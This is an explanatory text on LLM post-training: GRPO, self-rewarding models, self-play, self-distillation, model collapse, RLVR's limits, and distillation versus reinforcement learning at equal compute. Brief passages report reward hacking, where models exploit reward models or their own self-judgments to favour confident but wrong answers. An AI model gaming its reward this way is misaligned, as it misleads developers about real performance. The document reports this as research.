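Larger groups help with hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, compared with about 28% of groups of sixteen. The sum of the absolute advantages is largest when half the answers in a group are correct, so problems of medium difficulty are the most useful.

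The full objective adds two safeguards:

Objective = average over the group of [ min( ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A ) − β × KL ]

Here ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, training stops raising a correct answer's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its original value. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference version, as in RLHF.

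Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a critic to predict the final reward. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, and predicting the reward is especially hard with long reasoning because the model may later correct what it wrote at the start. DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, compared the two methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). With its usual settings, PPO did much worse than GRPO on mathematics, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it uses less memory and needs less tuning.

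DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model trained this way. DeepSeek started from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped SFT. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model's most common answer among several was scored. Some accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9% because they predate DeepSeek's revision of its paper.

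During training, the model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over earlier steps. DeepSeek had supplied no examples of this in post-training, but the base model's pretraining data contained many, because it included a large amount of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* explains the result as reinforcement learning picking out good solutions from plausible ones that the base model could already produce.

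The check also took a good deal of human work. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, and each needs an answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily mark them. For some contest problems with unpublished tests, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests, and DeepSeek used people's correct and incorrect submissions to select the ones that worked.

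DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. The resulting model reasoned well but mixed Chinese and English and scored only 46.6 on a standard test of following instructions. The later DeepSeek-R1, which added SFT and used reward models for general requests, scored 83.3.

### The model as its own judge

Some tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no answer key, so the model has to judge its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained the model with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each one out of five, three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for direct preference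 optimisation (DPO). The first round of DPO used about 4,000 pairs. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the second round, which used about 7,000 pairs.

| | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The wins come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 requests. The model's answers also became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 may have favored them for their length. But Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order. The model also improved as a judge without further training on grading, whereas a fixed reward model cannot improve.

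The model's judgments depended heavily on how the researchers worded its instructions. After ordinary SFT, it agreed with people on 65.1% of comparisons when the instructions awarded a point for each quality the answer had, but on only 26.6% when the instructions described five grades to choose from.

Despite its name, this method relied partly on other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared versions of the model during training to decide when training should stop. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on school word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-judged rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution.

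*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler judge, in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model already gives it. Putting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF gives:

P_new(y) = P_old(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

Suppose the model answers 106 to the sum 60% of the time and 96 the other 40%. With β at 1, the share of correct answers rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If the starting shares were reversed, the share of wrong answers would rise just as fast. This kind of judge makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy only where the model's most likely answer is already right. A judge that writes out its reasons can do better, but it still has no outside source to correct it.

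Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, removed the explicit judge. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already been through SFT and reuses the same data. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training uses the DPO loss with the answer from the dataset as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. With λ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, the ideal result of a round is:

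P_new(y) = P_old(y) × ( P_data(y) / P_old(y) )^(1/λ) / Z

If 80% of the letters in the dataset and 20% of the model's letters give a deadline for the repair, then three rounds of training with λ = 2 raise the model's share to 50%, 67% and then 74%. The gains keep shrinking, and the share never passes 80%. Chen and colleagues prove that training stops when the model matches the dataset, and they acknowledge that this limits what the method can achieve.

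SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds of training with 50,000 prompts. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1.0. After two rounds, the model scored higher than a version of the same model trained with DPO on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but they come from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations written by OpenAI's models. Their experiment therefore fits the definition of distillation better than the definition of self-improvement. It shows that a model can learn more from a teacher's finished answers when it is also trained to prefer them to its own.

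### The model writes the problems

Training on checked answers still requires a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes tasks and solves them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The tasks involve short programs. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer, so the check is reliable even for tasks the model can't solve.

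This is a stronger check than a model's own judgement, but it only works for tasks that a program can express. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues also published in 2025, drops that restriction. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. The challenger is trained to write questions that the solver gets right some of the time, since those are the most useful for GRPO training. But the model also supplies the reference answers, so an error it makes consistently can become part of the answer key.

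*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds some human data to R-Zero's training loop. Its method, R-Few, gives the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions, keeping those of medium difficulty. The paper compares R-Few with R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPICE on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. SPICE draws its questions from a large collection of documents, so the answers have a source outside the model.

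Later versions extend the idea to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. A proposer and a solver start from the same base model and take turns training. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, so it shifts to writing questions that take more steps to answer. The training needs no human-written questions or answers, but the text the search engine returns is usually written by people.

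*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. Both titles include the phrase "zero data", which is accurate for the training questions, but all these methods still start from a model trained on a vast amount of human text. A judge taken from the same model can also miss the errors that model makes, as in the self-rewarding experiments.

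### A hint in place of a teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as both student and teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a version for reasoning problems that have worked solutions. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher, which is the same model with the solution added to its prompt, then scores each token of that answer. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives the standard loss:

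Loss = average over the student's answers of the mean over tokens of KL( teacher with the solution, student without it )

This is forward KL, not the more usual reverse KL. For example, the student might give "92" a probability of 0.40 after "17 × 6 =", while the same model with the solution in its prompt might give it 0.02. Training would then lower the student's probability for "92".

STaR gave the model the answer as a hint before it wrote new reasoning, whereas here the model writes without the hint and gets corrections to its own attempt. A single worked solution can still be a poor guide if the student has taken a different but valid approach. *One Teacher, Many Views* addresses this problem.

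Lambert describes a related method, SDPO, in which the hint is another of the model's own rollouts, one that a checker has marked correct. This removes the need for somebody to write worked solutions, but prompts where every rollout fails are again useless.

The code-editor company Cursor used hints to train its coding model Composer 2.5, built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. As Lambert explains it, a judge model checks the rollouts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. If the model has called a function that doesn't exist, for example, the hint could name the ones that do. The program then recomputes the token probabilities with the hint in place, and training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards them. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the finished model shows the desired behaviour without needing the hint.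 Cursor combined this with other training signals, including whether the code was correct, so we can't tell from the final model's quality how much the hints contributed. The method needed coding tasks, a judge and the list of bugs.

Lv, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *PCSD*, training agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Each attempt, often dozens of actions long, receives a single reward at the end. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with descriptions of relevant skills in its prompt. Adding its token scores to GRPO raised the success rate by 15.6 points on one model and 13.3 on another, over GRPO alone. The method also scored about 6 points higher than an earlier way of weighting the teacher's scores, so part of the gain came from giving less weight to tokens where the teacher's support was brief or fading. Once trained, the agents did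 not need the skill descriptions.

Recent evidence suggests that, on reasoning problems, the model may learn little from the hint itself. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested *Self-Distilled Reasoner*'s method and SDPO on code, science, tool use and mathematics, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo-3-7B. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and much of them came from overfitting and the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. The training updates also pointed in a rather different direction from updates that would directly raise the expected reward.

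*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) isolates one such habit. Many current models can either reason at length before answering or answer straight away. When the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered straight away, the student improved at both 4 and 8 billion parameters, whether or not the teacher saw the solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) likewise calls such teachers "thinking switches". If that is right, the student in these experiments is mostly learning to give quick answers using an ability the model already shows when it reasons at length. This is still useful, because shorter answers take less compute, but it doesn't require a worked solution and adds little to what the model can do at its best.

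## How far self-improvement goes

Self-rewarding models improved even though a model can't learn new facts by judging its own answers. The usual explanation is that a model can recognise some good answers that it seldom writes.

### The gap between judging and writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something they could measure, the generation-verification gap:

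Gap = accuracy of the answers the judge accepts − accuracy of all the answers

Write p for the share of answers that are right, a for the share of right answers the judge accepts, and b for the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

Accuracy after filtering = p × a / ( p × a + (1 − p) × b )

A model that judges its own answers can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. For example, if a model gets half its sums right, then accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. If it accepts 75% of right and wrong answers alike, accuracy stays at 50%.

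A 10-point gap is impossible for a model that is already 95% accurate, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example this is 10 out of 50, or 20%. They measured both on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using base models because post-trained ones may already have been through self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. These are the results for Qwen2 when the model reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict:

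| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 1.3 | 4.5% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.4 | 16.5% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.5 | 20.2% |

The relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute when models used the steadier judging methods. Verdicts given without any reasoning were erratic, and filtering on them made some medium-sized models worse. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model writing the answers, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

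The task matters as much as the model's size. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about it. A model may also be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle. Checking a filled sudoku grid is much easier than filling it, but on small puzzles only the largest Qwen2 model benefited, going from 8.8% to 25.8% after filtering, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains plenty of graded mathematics but very little graded sudoku.

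### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the unused knowledge might be in answers that a model rates as most likely overall but can miss because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins a solution with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", it splits evenly between three continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.20. After "Let", it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it starts with "First" and misses the most likely answer.

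Finding the most probable answer can mean searching a huge number of possibilities, but calculating the probability of a given answer is quick. Huang and colleagues call any training "sharpening" if it shifts a model towards the answers that score highest on some measure of its own, such as this probability. They tested six tasks and seven models, and found that sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also helped, so a model can learn to produce directly the kind of answers that previously took 50 samples to find.

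Like any reward based on the model's own probabilities, sharpening helps only where the most likely answers are right. Those answers must also appear among the samples. The number of samples required grows with the average of 1/P, where P is the probability the model initially gives to its best answer. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in a million takes about a million samples to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities can avoid this sampling requirement. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers sometimes can, under further assumptions. *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that a model's initial capability limits self-play and self-refinement.

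### Repeated rounds without an outside check

Song and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds of judging and training keep helping, using Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. Some of the first round's improvement also didn't come from better reasoning. The two smallest models gained more than their gap could account for, because fine-tuning had also taught them to put the answer in the format the marking program required.

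A self-improvement loop can stall when a model judges its own answers. Suppose a model computing 17 × 6 + 4 answers 106, which is correct, half the time, 96 a quarter of the time through a slip, and 170 a quarter of the time because it adds 6 and 4 first. As a judge, it rejects 96 but accepts 170 because it makes the same order-of-operations error when checking. After one round of training on the accepted answers, it answers 106 two-thirds of the time and 170 one-third of the time. The judge now accepts every answer, so a second round changes nothing. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 67%, but the order-of-operations error has also become more common, rising from 25% to 33% of answers.

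Song and colleagues tracked this effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the model could no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. The fall did not occur when they used the true answers instead of the model's verdicts. It did occur when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter one, because the stronger judge still accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on those.

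A model can also learn to exploit its own judgments of its answers, much as it exploits a reward model in RLHF. Even before such training, models tend to give their own answers high scores. Song and colleagues found that the models they examined gave themselves ten out of ten more often than any other score. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it improved about as fast as it did with an answer key, but the reward could later favour answers that were confident and wrong.

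Combining different ways of judging answers can delay the stall. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, one method gave a gap of 5.3 points, another gave 2.8, and keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7. The combination worked because the methods made partly different mistakes, so it doesn't help with a misconception that affects both.

### Model collapse

Training on unchecked generated text can make a model steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on text written by the one before it, and found that rare content disappeared first. Suppose 1% of letters to landlords cite a particular housing law, and each model learns from 100 letters by its predecessor. The chance that none of them cites the law is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the chain can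 learn it. Real datasets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts. Small errors also accumulate along the chain.

Lambert calls this worry outdated because the problem mostly arises when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered text. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the first of these remedies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They began with linear regression, which can be solved exactly. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If developers instead keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many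 generations follow. Small language models behaved similarly.

Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but to get better the model still needs a check on its answers.

### Reliability or new ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks at least a model's final answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

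Pass@k can help to separate the two. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If two of eight answers are correct, the chance that a random four include at least one correct answer is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. If a model's true success rate on a problem is p, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

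On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts (k) | Base, easier | Base, harder | Base, average | After RLVR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
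| 64 | 100% | 73% | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead on one attempt and behind from eight attempts on.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, code and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

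Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by lucky guesses in 256 attempts. They read its solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's entropy, didn't close the gap. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they plotted, which they attribute to reasoning patterns it learned from the teacher.

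Even if RLVR only makes existing abilities reliable, it still has much room to improve. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Most users also need reliability, because one correct answer among a base model's 256 attempts helps only someone who can identify it.

### How training loses solutions, and whether it finds new ones

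In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces the loss to sampling rather than the reinforcement learning objective, whose exact solution makes every correct answer more likely, however rare. But if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing about that problem from them. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution disappear before it ever receives a reward.

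Zhou tested this account by changing GRPO. Before training on a problem, the program draws eight answers from the base model. If all eight fail, training on that problem only keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this version beat ordinary GRPO whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many. At least part of the loss is therefore avoidable, though the method can only preserve solutions the base model already had.

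The same mechanism may explain why true answers prevented the loss in Song and colleagues' experiments but not in Yue and colleagues'. A reliable checker stops training from favouring wrong answers, but it can't reward right answers that the model never samples. A few rounds of filtering on school problems would seldom expose that weakness.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to training for too long. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3%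 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck could account for some of the gains, because the base model has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts at a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts on average. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of rollouts that all failed, but they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which presumably steered the model away from its usual mistakes. A model can therefore make real gains on individual problems even when its overall pass@256 falls.

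*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025) had already argued that most RLVR runs were too short and too narrow to show new abilities. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty. The trained model had higher pass@k than the starting model at large k on many tests, and solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model already did well, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell. This may reconcile *ProRL* with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested mostly mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

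A few worked solutions from a teacher can make self-improvement much more effective. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared plain RLVR with a version that adds such solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem, chose 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models with this method and 0.5 points below them with plain RLVR. Because the teacher's solutions make this partly distillation, the result is better evidence for combining distillation with self-improvement than for self-improvement alone.

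Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of final outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training but clear by the end, and treats them as behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns arithmetic errors and the second concerns reasoning in general. The 13 features could also have been present in the base model all along but too weak to detect at the start.

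Ordinary RLVR on mathematics therefore seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Longer training, more varied tasks and a greater focus on problems the model always fails can add new abilities. However, these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier laboratories train much larger models for much longer.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how far longer training takes a model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

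R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the success rate before training, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. The formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Success rate |
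|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 59% |

The first 5,000 hours add 15 points, and going from 20,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than five.

The curve is useful because developers can fit it early. When the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Laboratories can therefore compare training recipes on shorter runs and reserve the large budget for the best one.

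Some choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. But computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling itself from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model, longer answers or larger batches could raise it too. So a flattening curve shows the limit of one model trained with one recipe, and a recipe that looks better after a short run can have a lower ceiling.

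The fit measures average success per attempt on problems from the same pool as the training data. That average can rise to the ceiling without the model solving any problem its base model couldn't solve, so the fit doesn't settle whether training gives a model new abilities.

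## Distillation against reinforcement learning at equal compute

A developer with access to a stronger model can improve a small model by training it with reinforcement learning or by distilling the stronger model into it. Three comparisons from 2025 favoured distillation, one of them at a tenth of the cost. A later study at Salesforce counted the arithmetic operations for both methods and mostly favoured reinforcement learning. All four comparisons used RLVR on problems with checkable answers, not RLHF.

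### Three results in favour of distillation

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained another with SFT on 800,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
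|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning brought the base model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size. Distillation did better on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve small models, but that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

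DeepSeek didn't match the compute of the two runs, and the distilled model also benefited from the reinforcement learning used to train its 671-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning may also be least effective on small base models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and made no meaningful progress on AIME.

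The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the compute used as well as the scores. Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on larger models' finished answers, then trained it further on mathematics and code with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
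|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised pass@64, which reinforcement learning left unchanged, and the Qwen team took this as a sign that the teacher had widened the range of problems the student could solve. That evidence is weak because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one more problem solved. The rise on AIME 2025 was also one problem. The average scores are more reliable because each is based on 64 attempts per problem.

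Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this result in October 2025. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, which gave 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps.

The lab estimated that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further SFT, not than reinforcement learning. From the trend in the SFT scores, it estimated that reaching 70% with SFT would take about 2 million prompts. The extra SFT would use about 1,500 EFLOP, where one EFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. On-policy distillation used 82 EFLOP for the student and 84 for the teacher, a total of 166, so the extra SFT would use about 9 times as much. If the developer also has to generate the teacher's answers for SFT, the SFT figure rises by 3,400 EFLOP and the ratio to about 30.

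Nobody trained the student on 2 million prompts, so both ratios depend on the trend continuing that far. The lab also calculated the teacher's compute as if it were Qwen3-32B, although it had used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Using the smaller teacher's compute would raise the ratio of 9 to about 15. For reinforcement learning, the lab quoted the Qwen team's 17,920 GPU-hours and judged that to be roughly the compute needed for SFT on 2 million prompts. Its figures therefore support the claim that on-policy distillation takes less compute than more SFT, but add little independent evidence about reinforcement learning.

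### Counting operations

In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce looked for a fairer comparison of on-policy distillation (OPD) with GRPO. They used a language model to read 406 papers on OPD posted between October 2025 and August 2026. In 70 of these, researchers used a separate teacher at least as large as the student and also ran GRPO. In three of the 70, they claimed that distillation needed less compute, but they did not measure it in operations.

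Liu and colleagues' own count starts from a standard approximation. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and a training update takes about six. In GRPO, the student runs once to write the token and once more to recompute its probability, and then the update follows. On-policy distillation adds one run of the teacher. With N_s and N_t for the number of parameters in the student and the teacher, the cost per token is:

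GRPO = 2N_s + 2N_s + 6N_s = 10N_s

On-policy distillation = 10N_s + 2N_t

For a student with 4 billion parameters, this gives the following costs, in billions of operations per token:

| | Student | Teacher | Total | Relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Distillation, 8-billion teacher | 40 | 16 | 56 | 1.4 |
| Distillation, 32-billion teacher | 40 | 64 | 104 | 2.6 |

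Answer length can affect compute more than teacher size does. Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with eight answers each. If GRPO's answers average 1,500 tokens, a step takes about 0.03 EFLOP. If the distilled student's answers run to a limit of 7,168 tokens and the teacher has 8 billion parameters, a step takes about 0.21 EFLOP, nearly seven times as much. The longer answers account for a factor of about 4.8, and the teacher for a factor of 1.4.

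When Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into its own base model, the student's answers averaged more than 7,000 tokens by the ninth step. Trained with GRPO instead, the same student wrote answers of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for about the first 55 steps and ended at 3,813.

### Outside teachers at equal compute

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teachers were Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already post-trained. Distillation and reinforcement learning started from the same student and used the same prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The mathematics score averages results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023.

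GRPO was generally more accurate than distillation for the same compute. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 33.9% in mathematics after 10.1 EFLOP and 38.8% at its best. With distillation from Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 34.2% after 27.2 EFLOP, and with a 14-billion-parameter teacher it stayed below 32%.

The difference was much larger on code. The same student, trained on LiveCodeBench problems and tested on newer ones, gave these results:

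| | Best accuracy reported | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4% | 0.6 EFLOP |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 45.7 EFLOP |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 28.7% | 68.7 EFLOP |

Liu and colleagues then picked mathematics problems that should suit distillation, because the 1.7-billion-parameter student failed them in all 32 attempts and Qwen3-4B solved them more than 60% of the time. GRPO still did better than distillation on held-out problems of the same kind, even though the training problems should have given it almost nothing to learn from. It also did better in the seven other groups they sorted by difficulty. The student could probably solve some of these problems occasionally, which is all GRPO needs. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 attempts in a row.

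The methods also ranked in the same order when the batch size, the KL divergence estimator or the training software changed, though the gap was sometimes small. With the best learning rate for each method, the smallest student reached 18.9% after 7.8 EFLOP of GRPO and 18.4% after 14.3 EFLOP of distillation.

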